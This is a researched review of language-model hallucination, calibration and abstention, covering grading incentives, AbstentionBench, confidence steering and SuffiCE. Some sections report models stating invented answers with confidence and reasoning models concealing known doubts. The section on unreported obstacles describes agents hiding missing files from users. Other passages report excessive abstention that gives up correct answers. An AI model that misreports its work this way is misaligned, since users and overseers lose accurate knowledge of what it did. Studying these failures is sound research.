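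Suppose a person's birthday never appeared in training, and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the cutoff, so the model marks every date as false. It is wrong about all the true items, which make up half the test, so err_test is 1/2. The valid replies are the true date and "I don't know", so the second term is 2/364. No reply is above the cutoff, so $\delta$ is zero. The theorem therefore gives a lower bound of about 99.5% on the share of the model's answers that are false. The actual share is 364/365, or 99.7%.

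The proof deals with the two kinds of mistake separately. If the model marks a false statement as true, it must have given that statement a fairly high probability, so the model will sometimes write it. True statements that the model marks as false are among its low-probability replies. A calibrated model writes low-probability replies as often as they occur in the training text, but its probabilities don't separate the true ones from the false ones, and nearly all the possible ones are false.

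The theorem is informative only when false replies far outnumber valid ones, so it is almost useless for a true/false question (the paper has a separate bound for multiple choice). It also assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text contains many, which should lead the model to make more errors. The bound is weak unless $\delta$ is small. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no false statements, but its $\delta$ is close to 1 if the training text rarely contains that reply, so the bound allows an error rate of zero.

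Some errors look similar but have a different cause, and a better model can remove them. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and counted one. By contrast, if a message is securely encrypted, no model without the key can do better than guess what it says, even though the encrypted text in a sense contains the answer.

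### Facts that appear once

The theorem leads to a way to estimate how often a base model will be wrong about facts like birthdays. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times. Famous people whose birthdays come up repeatedly account for 800 of these mentions, and the other 200 are of people whose birthdays appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, that 20% share estimates the chance that the next birthday mentioned will belong to somebody new. If many names have turned up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all.

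The model may get those 200 birthdays right, because it could have memorised them. The errors in the proof come from people who never appeared in the training data. The model has no information about their birthdays, so it can't do better than guessing a random date.

If $s$ is the share that appears once and $N$ is the number of training examples, then with at least 99% probability

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} \;-\; \delta.$$

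With $s$ = 20%, a calibrated model trained on 100 million examples has an error rate of at least 18%. With a million examples, the third term is much larger and the lower bound falls to about 8%. The paper also describes a calibrated learner whose error rate is at most slightly above $s$, so for large collections the estimate can't be far off.

This assumes that people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. A user who asks only about private individuals would get far more false answers. So would one who asks about unpublished records, because none of the answers are in the training text.

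The theory treats "I don't know" as one more reply for the model to imitate. The calibrated learner in the proof gives that reply about an unfamiliar person as often as it appears in training text about such people. People seldom publish that they don't know somebody's birthday, so a base model that imitates such text will usually give a date.

### Calibrated and still wrong

Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small because miscalibration leaves an easy improvement available. The loss that pretraining minimises is the logarithmic score on the real text. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, work through the calculation. Let $A$ be the set of replies above the cutoff, $\hat p(A)$ the total probability the model gives them, and $p(A)$ their share of the training text. If we multiply the model's probability for each of these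 replies by $1+a$ and rescale everything to add up to 1, the loss becomes

$$\ell(a) = \log\bigl(1+a\,\hat p(A)\bigr) - p(A)\log(1+a) + \text{constant},$$

and its slope at $a=0$ is $\hat p(A) - p(A)$. The size of this slope is $\delta$. If the model gives these replies 60% of its probability but they make up only 50% of the text, the slope is 0.1, and making them slightly less likely would lower the loss. A model that has finished learning shouldn't have such a simple improvement left.

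This is a much weaker kind of calibration than a low ECE, because it compares the totals at only one cutoff. But even perfect calibration wouldn't prevent false answers. The model that gives each date a probability of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated, since each date is right one time in 365. To answer, it still has to write one date, and the reader sees "15 June" but not the 1/365, which is only in the token probabilities.

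The theorem therefore doesn't show that chatbots must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it used only a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and answered "I don't know" to everything else. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) pairs this with a stronger claim by Xu and others, who proved that no language model can match the correct answer on every possible input. The two results are probably compatible, because a model that answers "I don't know" fails to match the correct answer without stating anything false.

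### An exam where a blank earns nothing

In principle, post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" whenever it would otherwise guess. A proposed reason developers haven't fully done this is that most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Guessing a random birthday then earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Under this scoring, any answer with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

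OpenAI's announcement shows how this affects a ranking by comparing two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Always "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% | 0% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% | 0% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% | 100% |
| Points per 100 questions, errors cost 1 | −4 | −51 | 0 |
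| Points per 100 questions, errors cost 3 | −56 | −201 | 0 |

The older o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, although three-quarters of its answers are wrong. Even a small penalty for wrong answers would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. But gpt-5-thinking-mini still answered too readily for a test with penalties. It was right on only 46% of the questions it attempted and would have scored higher by abstaining on all of them. Neither model had been told to expect a penalty.

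*Why Language Models Hallucinate* reviews ten influential tests in an appendix. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to mark replies out of ten. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors. An honest "I don't know" may therefore score below a partly invented answer.

One of the nine, Humanity's Last Exam, also reports calibration error, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a model that gets every answer wrong and states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. If a model states 0% confidence but gets every answer right, it has the worst possible calibration error, even though it never says anything false.

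The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and subtract $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong one. If the model's chance of being right is $q$, its expected score for answering is

$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $q$ is above $t$. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1, and 90% means a penalty of 9. At 75% the penalty is 3 (the paper misprints it as 2), and the birthday guess has an expected score of about −2.99. Below the threshold, abstaining always wins.

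Several school exams have worked this way. *Paper close reading why language models hallucinate*, a blog post from April 2026, gives the example of the American SAT before 2016, which deducted a quarter of a point for each wrong answer. That corresponds to a threshold of 20%, the chance of guessing correctly among five options, so a student who could rule out even one option was better off guessing.

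Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the question because otherwise no single behaviour is best. A cautious model would do well if the hidden penalty were 9 but badly if it were 0. If the threshold is stated, one model can be best at every level by answering only when its confidence is above the threshold, which they call behavioural calibration. Researchers can check for this by repeating the test at different thresholds and seeing how the model's errors change, without asking it to state its confidence as a number.

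Horokh and Rizzo report a small experiment on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more often when the prompt stated that abstaining would earn partial credit. The lecture also described a test of a simple safeguard that runs a model twice and answers "I don't know" if the two replies disagree. The safeguard raised scores when the prompt stated the marking scheme and lowered them when it didn't. It can't catch an error the model makes every time, such as the answer "Asian Football Confederation" in van Buuren's experiment.

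### How post-training changes calibration

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration is a pair of graphs in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, but the match was much weaker after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for replies that score well.

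The miscalibration caused by training is sometimes easy to correct. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that a chatbot trained on human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but temperature scaling largely fixed this on several tests, so the model's probabilities had mostly become too extreme. It also warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that temperature scaling can't undo.

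Newer measurements on open models mostly agree that post-training can worsen calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) grouped answers with the same meaning and found that base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered immediately. Post-training could make them overconfident. Reasoning step by step before answering also worsened calibration, making the base models underconfident on mathematics.

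*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compared six base models with their chatbot versions. Training on instructions raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1. Adding the markers that format a prompt as a conversation raised ECE by another 2.7. ECE rose even more in some of the models that Huang and colleagues tested on factual questions, from 0.018 to 0.262 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.017 to 0.264 in Mistral Nemo.

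Part of this would happen even if nobody preferred confident answers. A model rewarded only for right answers does best by always writing the most likely one. For Wagner and Abend's coin, which lands heads 70% of the time, reinforcement learning therefore pushes the token probability of "heads" towards 100%, whereas the logarithmic score used in pretraining is best at 70%. The same model could still correctly say 70% if asked for its confidence, so a rise in token-based ECE is weaker evidence about stated confidence than it seems.

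*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) supports this explanation. It trained the small model Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data, which included questions about whether its own answers were right. Training the model to predict the correct replies, with the same kind of loss as pretraining, restored the good calibration that earlier reinforcement learning had damaged. More reinforcement learning improved accuracy but hardly changed AUROC, which went from 0.806 to 0.809. ECE fell slightly, but only because accuracy rose closer to the model's high confidence.

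*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023), however, found that most of the damage to calibration came from instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback added little. Instruction tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, so the loss can't be the whole explanation. The content of the examples probably matters too. If a person writes an example using a fact the model hasn't learned, the example trains the model to state facts it hasn't learned. In *Know When You're Wrong*, by contrast, many of the examples were the model's own correct solutions.

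All these measurements used questions with published answers. They show that post-training often makes token probabilities too high, but they don't show how much of the overconfidence about private or future facts comes from post-training.

### Raters who like confident answers

Another explanation for guessing is how people rate replies during training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones, and that the reward model, a program trained to predict their ratings, learns to favor the same answers. The chatbot then gets a higher score for inventing a plausible answer than for admitting ignorance. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that training on human feedback can lead models to adjust their confidence to agree with the user.

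Raters' taste for confidence could easily operate alongside the grading incentive, but there is little direct evidence that it causes miscalibration. If it were the main cause, training on raters' judgments should have clearly damaged calibration in the 2023 comparison, and it did little damage. However, that study used early open models, and the GPT-4 graphs suggest the opposite.

The April 2026 blog post suggests a simpler problem, that raters may not know the answer either. A rater who can't look up a stranger's birthday can't mark "15 June" as wrong, even if she has no particular liking for confident replies. This also limits what penalties can achieve. Suppose that a guess is almost certainly false, the grader catches a share $d$ of false answers, and the rest earn a full point. The expected score for guessing is about

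$$(1-d) - d\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive whenever $d$ is below $1-t$. With a threshold of 75%, guessing pays unless the grader catches at least a quarter of the false answers. A test with an answer key should manage that easily, but a rater reading a reply about somebody's private records may not.

### Objections to the grading argument

Vempala, a co-author of the paper, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Vempala, 2025). The paper proves that guessing raises scores on most tests, but it has no experiment showing that training with a different scoring method makes a model guess less.

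The blog post asks why, if post-training is aimed at scores on ordinary tests, the leading companies' models now hallucinate less even as those scores keep rising. In the post's repeat of the birthday question, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both declined to give a date. DeepSeek's latest chat model still invented one three times in a row, and reasoning at length didn't help. But it said it didn't know when the prompt mentioned that it could.

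The improvement suggests that developers can resist the incentive. OpenAI accepted a slightly lower SimpleQA accuracy for gpt-5-thinking-mini in exchange for far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues' argument requires only that such a choice lowers a developer's scores on most public rankings. They also argue that adding a few good hallucination tests would have little influence while hundreds of other tests reward guessing. The DeepSeek result fits their view too, since the model could recognise when it didn't know an answer but guessed by default.

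In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing argues that the remedy would be bad for business, because users would leave a chatbot that said "I don't know" to 30% of their questions, and checking its own confidence would make each reply cost more to compute. He calls 30% a conservative estimate based on the paper, but the paper doesn't estimate how many users' questions a chatbot can't answer. Its 20% figure comes from a hypothetical example about birthdays. The threshold can also be set low when errors do little harm, and at $t = 0$ the model makes its best guess. Xing's point about incentives is harder to answer, because better scoreboards won't help much if customers prefer a confident guess.

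Choosing the threshold is hard. Horokh and Rizzo note that a wrong birthday is usually harmless but could be dangerous if a hospital used it to identify a patient. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty depends on the use, but they argue that somewhat arbitrary thresholds are good enough for a test as long as they appear in the question. They also admit that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. "Sometime in autumn" would have been a true and fairly informative answer about Kalai's birthday, but it would count as wrong on most tests.

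Giving models search tools doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still pays whenever the search finds nothing.

### Whether the tests have changed

Developers have somewhat changed how they test their own models. According to Horokh and Rizzo, Anthropic used a net score in 2026 that gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. This amounts to a threshold of 50%, so it still rewards a guess with a 51% chance of being right. Researchers have also built separate tests of abstention, such as AbstentionBench, but Kalai and colleagues wanted changes to the tests that already dominate the rankings.

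Those seem to have changed little. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, from September 2026, says that most benchmarks still give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer and that evaluations generally don't measure calibration. It takes the first point from the 2025 paper without a new count, so it could have missed recent changes. No published evidence shows that any of the ten tests in the original survey has adopted stated confidence thresholds for its main score.

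## AbstentionBench and whether models decline to answer

People who argue for penalising wrong answers assume that models often guess when they should decline. In 2025, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta tested 20 models with *AbstentionBench*, a collection of more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Some of the questions can be answered. For the others, a model should say that it doesn't know, point out a problem with the question or ask for the missing detail.

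Most of the questions in AbstentionBench come from existing datasets. The researchers made others by deleting everything before the final sentence of maths and science problems, which left questions such as "How many bolts in total does it take?" The table gives an example of each kind of unanswerable question and how often Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, abstained on that kind.

| Kind of question | Example | Abstained |
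|---|---|---|
| Outdated knowledge | Which incumbent president most recently ran for re-election and lost? | 95% |
| Unclear intent | When did "we" last miss the NCAA tournament? | 82% |
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | 79% |
| Subjective | Who is the most innovative living inventor? | 73% |
| Missing context | A counsellor was advising Betty and James. Who wants to major in STEM? | 69% |
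| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? | 53% |

Abstention rates varied much more between individual datasets. Models abstained almost every time on one set of unknowable questions and almost never on medical questions from which the researchers had removed all information about the patient.

### What counts as abstaining

AbstentionBench counts a reply as abstaining if it expresses serious doubt, adds a caveat, corrects a false premise or covers several interpretations, even if it also gives a partial answer. A forecaster who gave Spain a 10% chance of hosting the 2050 Olympics would probably count as abstaining. The test therefore measures whether a reply shows doubt more than whether it withholds an answer.

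Llama 3.1 8B was also the judge that decided which replies were abstentions. It correctly classified 88% of the replies that the researchers had labelled by hand, but it recognised only 83% of the abstentions. Even a model that always abstained might therefore fall well short of a perfect score. The judge's prompt also included a label showing whether the model should abstain on each question. The prompt warned that this label could be wrong, but the label could still lead the judge to count a vague reply as an abstention.

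AbstentionBench mainly measures recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A model could get perfect recall by never answering, so the researchers also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Precision was close to 100% for most models on most datasets, and the researchers conclude that models rarely abstain too much.

That conclusion depends on how many of the questions are unanswerable. Suppose a model abstains on 70% of unanswerable questions and 5% of answerable ones. On a test with 1,000 of each, it abstains 750 times and is right to do so 700 times, so its precision is 93%. If only 50 of a user's 1,000 questions are unanswerable, the same model abstains on 35 of those and about 48 of the others, so its precision falls to 42%.

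### Size, instructions and reasoning training

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| o1 | 80% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B (Qwen2.5 32B with reasoning training) | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (Llama 3.3 70B with reasoning training) | 81% | 46% |

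Model size made almost no difference. The largest Llama 3.1 model has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its recall was only 2 points higher.

Reasoning training reduced abstention recall in the two cases where the researchers could compare a model with the one it was built from. Recall fell by 28 points for s1.1 and by 20 for DeepSeek R1 Distill, which gives the 24% average drop in the paper's abstract. It fell even on maths and science, where reasoning models are strongest. Allowing s1.1 to reason for longer improved its accuracy but left its abstention the same or made it worse.

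The procedure may exaggerate this drop. After a reasoning model had used up to about 4,000 tokens, the researchers ended its reasoning and inserted a cue such as "Final Answer:", which the ordinary models didn't get. This cue would make a model less likely to ask what the question was about. In the bolts example, s1.1 had considered the Golden Gate Bridge, the Channel Tunnel and the Three Gorges Dam when its reasoning stopped mid-sentence. It then answered 1,000,000.

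Other results in the paper suggest a smaller effect. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had about the same recall as GPT-4o, and changing its reasoning effort had no consistent effect. On the shortened science questions, its recall was 63% with low effort, 78% with medium and 60% with high. The researchers tested Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered average recall from 53% to 51% in the small version and from 67% to 66% in the large one. So reasoning training can probably reduce abstention, but drops of 20 points or more may be particular to these two models and the way the researchers ran them.

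An earlier stage of Tülu's training, in which the model imitates example answers, matters more for questions with missing evidence. This stage made the small model abstain more on most kinds of unanswerable question, but much less when the context lacked a key detail. The researchers suspect that the training examples included few questions of this kind.

A system prompt, an instruction the model reads before the user's question, made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often without much loss of precision. It told them to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to ask for clarification when a question was unclear. The researchers doubt that this fixes what they call models' inability to reason about uncertainty. But if an instruction makes a model abstain on the right questions, the model must already have been able to recognise some of them, so at least part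 of the problem is how models behave by default.

These 2025 results are for models that are now old, and the newer evidence above is mixed. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 declined to guess a stranger's birthday, but GPT-5 abstained less often than GPT-4o on the medical questions with the correct option removed.

### Unsure and answering anyway

One of the shortened maths problems asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down a wall when it is 3 metres above the ground. It leaves out the ladder's length and the speed of its base, which the original problem presumably gave. The missing length comes up several times in s1.1's reasoning. The model tried 5 metres, then 6, then worked backwards from the answer options. Its final answer was 6√2 metres per second, with no mention of the missing length or the guesses.

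This pattern was common. When the judge also read the reasoning, it found more expressions of doubt than in the final answers alone, but precision fell because reasoning models also express doubt about questions they go on to answer correctly. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often don't abstain when a problem is unsolvable.

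A model can therefore fail to abstain either because it is too confident or because its confidence, though low, is still above its threshold for answering. Abstention recall alone can't distinguish these failures.

### Measuring confidence first, then offering a way out

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured confidence and abstention separately in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. Their four-phase experiment tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, which they had converted to multiple choice with four options.

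In the first phase, the models had to choose an answer. The researchers recorded the token probability of each choice, then showed each model its answer and asked it to pick one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In the second phase, they added a fifth option for abstaining and told the models to use it if no answer was clearly correct.

Token-probability confidence from the first phase predicted abstention in the second better than the question's difficulty or subject did. This is good evidence that confidence matters, because the models couldn't abstain when the researchers measured it. But the models needed very different levels of confidence to answer. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence, and Gemma at about 38%. Among the four models analyzed, abstention rates ranged from roughly 30% for Gemma to 82% for DeepSeek. The researchers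 left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained only 4% of the time.

The third phase changed Gemma's internal activity directly. The researchers averaged its activations over 25 questions where it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, then subtracted the average over 25 where the preference was weak. They added or subtracted this difference while Gemma answered 500 other questions. At the strongest settings, Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when they pushed it towards low confidence and 7% when they pushed it towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% at the low-confidence setting and 53.7% at the high-confidence one, which implies that about half of the extra answers were right.

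This shows that the activity affects abstention, but less clearly that it represents confidence. The researchers chose the 50 questions by how strongly Gemma preferred its answer to the abstention option, so the difference may partly represent a tendency to answer. They estimate that 67% of the effect came from probability moving between the abstention option and the real answers. But Gemma always chose the most probable option, so taking probability away from the abstention option is nearly the same as making Gemma abstain less.

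The fourth phase used a prompt with an instruction to abstain if confidence was below a stated threshold, much as Kalai and colleagues propose for tests. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, although Gemma needed a reworded prompt, but they didn't follow the rule exactly. A model with 80% confidence should answer at any threshold below 80%, but GPT-4o already abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%. DeepSeek reached that rate at 76%, close to the ideal.

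### Which kind of confidence was better calibrated

Kumaran and colleagues report an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence and 0.03 to 0.11 for token-probability confidence. This comparison is unfair to stated confidence because they had already corrected the token probabilities with temperature scaling. The table shows both kinds of confidence before and after a correction fitted on 1,000 other questions.

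| Model | Stated ECE, raw | Token ECE, raw | Stated ECE, corrected | Token ECE, corrected | Stated AUROC | Token AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.388 | 0.018 | 0.033 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.257 | 0.001 | 0.037 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.159 | 0.242 | 0.032 | 0.107 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.187 | 0.290 | 0.005 | 0.079 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in three of the four models before correction, and in all four after it. But stated confidence was hardly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so its low corrected ECE is of little use. Token probabilities separated them better, as measured by AUROC, which neither correction should improve.

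Stated confidence helped to predict when a model would abstain even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. So the models' decisions seem to depend partly on a signal that only weakly predicts whether they are right. The decisions also depend on something else, because Gemma's activations predicted its abstentions considerably better than the two confidence measures combined.

### The cost of too much caution

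Every question in this experiment had a right answer among the options, so every abstention gave up a chance to be correct. GPT-4o got 637 of the 1,000 questions right and 363 wrong without the abstention option. When it could abstain, it did so on 566 questions and got 300 right and 134 wrong. The option therefore reduced errors by 229 and correct answers by 337.

Whether this was worthwhile depends on how bad an error is. In the table, a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer incurs a penalty that varies.

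| Penalty for a wrong answer | Always answering | GPT-4o's choices | Never answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 637 | 300 | 0 |
| 1 | 274 | 166 | 0 |
| 2 | −89 | 32 | 0 |
| 3 | −452 | −102 | 0 |

GPT-4o's choices about which questions to skip beat both answering everything and answering nothing only when the penalty for an error is between about 1.5 and 2.2. With a lower penalty, it should have answered everything, and with a higher one, nothing. The range is narrow because GPT-4o wasn't very good at choosing which questions to skip. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 64% to 69%, and the figures suggest that it would have got about 60% of the skipped ones right.

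This caution was partly due to the prompt, which included a false warning that some questions might have no correct answer and added that it is "better to be safe than sorry". Caution was a reasonable response to those instructions. The table also includes no penalty for abstaining, although a user who gets no answer may have to pay a specialist or go without one.

### Declining work that could lose money

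Barkan and colleagues offered models programming contracts in which a failure cost as much as a success earned, so a model would maximise its average profit by accepting whenever its chance of success was above 50%.

The models' decisions were mostly consistent with their own estimates. For each model, a cutoff on its estimated chance of success correctly predicted nearly all its decisions, once the researchers let the cutoff vary with how much money the model had made so far. The cutoffs were generally above 50%, which means the models were averse to risk. For example, a model that accepts only when its estimate is above 70% behaves as if losing a dollar were about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as bad as gaining one is good.

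They still accepted too many bad contracts because their estimates were too high, and every model was still overconfident after nine contracts. In the ladder example, by contrast, s1.1 had noticed the problem and answered anyway, so a stricter rule for when to answer would have helped. A stricter rule for accepting contracts only partly makes up for bad estimates, because the models also turn down work they could have done. Even so, GPT-4.5 and the other Claude Sonnet models substantially raised their profits, as Sonnet 3.5 had, mainly by accepting fewer contracts.

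The setup made models more likely to be cautious and to make decisions that matched their estimates. Each model wrote its estimate immediately before its decision in the same reply, so a mismatch would have been obvious. The researchers also instructed it to decline any contract it wasn't confident about and to learn from earlier failures. They turned off extended reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before estimating its chances. Models that can reason first, or that aren't reminded to be careful, might behave differently.

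### Obstacles that go unreported

An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task, can hide missing evidence without making any false claim. Suppose someone asks for a summary of a company's four quarterly reports and one file is missing. The agent could stop, or it could summarise the other three and mention the gap. The worst choice is to summarise three and present the result as covering the whole year.

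When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it reported that they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. An instruction to report obstacles can't help with one the model hasn't detected, so this result, like the system prompt that increased abstention, suggests that the models had often detected the obstacle but didn't report it by default.

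The omission can mislead the user about the evidence. In the earlier example about two firms, suppose an agent can't open the mailbox and reports only that it found no email. A user who assumes the search worked will lower the probability of a deal to 20%, when it should stay at 48%.

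## SuffiCE and training confidence to follow the evidence

An agent that can't open a mailbox has to decide, before it has an answer to check, whether to answer anyway or keep looking. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, trained models to make this judgement. Their method, SuffiCE (Sufficiency Confidence Estimation), shows a model the same question with different pieces of evidence and trains its confidence to match how often it answers correctly with each.

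### Two requirements

The researchers call their goal evidence-state calibration. The confidence must come from the question and the evidence alone, before the model answers. It must meet the ordinary standard of calibration across all the evidence states and also show evidence sensitivity, meaning that when the evidence for a question changes, confidence should change by as much as the chance of a right answer does.

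Ordinary calibration isn't enough because errors in different evidence states can cancel out. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time without a key document and 90% of the time with it, and the two states are equally common. If its confidence is 50% in both, it is perfectly calibrated on average but off by 40 percentage points in each state (a squared error of 0.16). Its confidence also doesn't help in deciding whether to look for the document.

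Li and colleagues split the squared error into two parts to show the difference. Suppose a question has $m$ evidence states, with confidence $c_s$ and chance of success $p_s$ in state $s$, and averages $\bar c$ and $\bar p$. Then

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_s (c_s-p_s)^2 = (\bar c-\bar p)^2 + \frac{1}{2m^2}\sum_{s,t}\bigl[(c_t-c_s)-(p_t-p_s)\bigr]^2.$$

The first term on the right compares the model's average confidence on the question with its average success. The second compares the change in confidence with the change in success for every pair of states. In the example, the first term is zero. Between the two states, success changes by 0.8 and confidence doesn't change, so the pair contributes 0.64 in each direction. This makes the second term 1.28/8 = 0.16, which is the whole error. The error for a full test is the average over questions, weighted by each question's number of states.

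Confidence can meet both requirements and still be wrong. Suppose a model's success rate is 30% and then 50% in the two states of one question, and 50% and then 70% in those of another. If its confidence is 40% and then 60% on both questions, it rises by the right amount on each. The average success rate is also 40% across the states with 40% confidence and 60% across those with 60% confidence, but the model's confidence is 10 points off in every state. SuffiCE avoids this problem by training confidence directly on the success rate in each state.

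### Ten answers for each evidence state

The researchers used three sets of questions. MIMIC has real emergency admissions, and the model chooses among four abdominal diseases. MedQA has cases based on the American medical licensing exam, and the model names the diagnosis. MuSiQue has general-knowledge questions that require three linked facts, each in its own paragraph.

For the patients, every evidence state included the medical history and a different selection of the physical examination, imaging and other tests. For MuSiQue, the states ranged from no text to all three supporting paragraphs. Related but unhelpful paragraphs replaced any missing supporting paragraphs, so every state with text had three paragraphs and length didn't indicate how many were useful.

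The model then answered ten times in each evidence state. If three answers were right, the success rate $\hat p$ was 30%. As in the work by Joren and colleagues, an incomplete text can be enough if the model learned the rest in training, so the same evidence state may be sufficient for one model but not for another.

Finally, a separate prompt asked whether the available information was sufficient, with the reply A for "answer now" or S for "seek more information". The model's confidence is the probability of A as a share of the two:

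$$c = \frac{P(A)}{P(A)+P(S)}.$$

The researchers trained a copy of the model to minimise

$$-\hat p\log c-(1-\hat p)\log(1-c),$$

which is the logarithmic score applied to a success rate. With a success rate of 30%, the loss is lowest when $c$ is 0.3. The model that answers the questions doesn't change, so the training can improve only the confidence.

This gives the token probability a fixed meaning, which Wagner and Abend showed with a coin example that it usually lacks. It also means that a system shouldn't sample A or S from these probabilities. If it did, it would answer 30% of the time when it had a 30% chance of being right. It should instead compare that 30% with a threshold that depends on how harmful an error would be.

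### How much simple rescaling achieves

Li and colleagues tested three Qwen models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and the larger Kimi K2.6. They compared SuffiCE with the same A-or-S probability before training, with stated confidence, and with Platt scaling, which adjusts the untrained probability using two fitted numbers. Platt scaling can raise or lower a model's confidence overall, but it can't change which states get more confidence than others.

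SuffiCE lowered the Brier score by 20% to 60% compared with the probability before training, but by only 5% to 28% compared with Platt scaling. Averaged over the 12 combinations of model and question set, the score was 0.172 before training, 0.117 with Platt scaling and 0.100 with SuffiCE. Platt scaling, which fits only two numbers, therefore achieved about three-quarters of SuffiCE's improvement.

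The table shows the results for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. The "change correlation" measures whether confidence rises most when new evidence raises success most.

| | MIMIC | MedQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 81% | 50% | 25% |
| Brier score, untrained | 0.124 | 0.268 | 0.197 |
| Brier score, rescaled | 0.110 | 0.134 | 0.099 |
| Brier score, SuffiCE | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.078 |
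| AUROC, untrained or rescaled | 0.689 | 0.746 | 0.752 |
| AUROC, SuffiCE | 0.819 | 0.815 | 0.828 |
| Change correlation, rescaled | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Change correlation, SuffiCE | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The strongest argument for training is that it improves AUROC and change correlation, because rescaling can't improve AUROC and improves change correlation less. On MuSiQue, a model that answered only the 10% of questions where its confidence was highest was right 69% of the time with SuffiCE and 55% with the untrained probability.

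These Brier scores compare confidence with a success rate, not with a single right or wrong answer, so they aren't comparable with the scores in forecasting tests. Ten answers measure a success rate fairly well, so a perfect estimator would score below 0.01. A score of 0.100 corresponds to a typical error of about 32 percentage points in a single evidence state, so the trained confidence was still often far off.

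The test sets were also small, with 60 admissions, 63 exam cases and 80 MuSiQue questions. The paper's margins of error account for variation between three training runs, but not for chance in which questions were tested. That chance could easily explain SuffiCE's smallest advantages over Platt scaling, though SuffiCE scored better in all 12 combinations.

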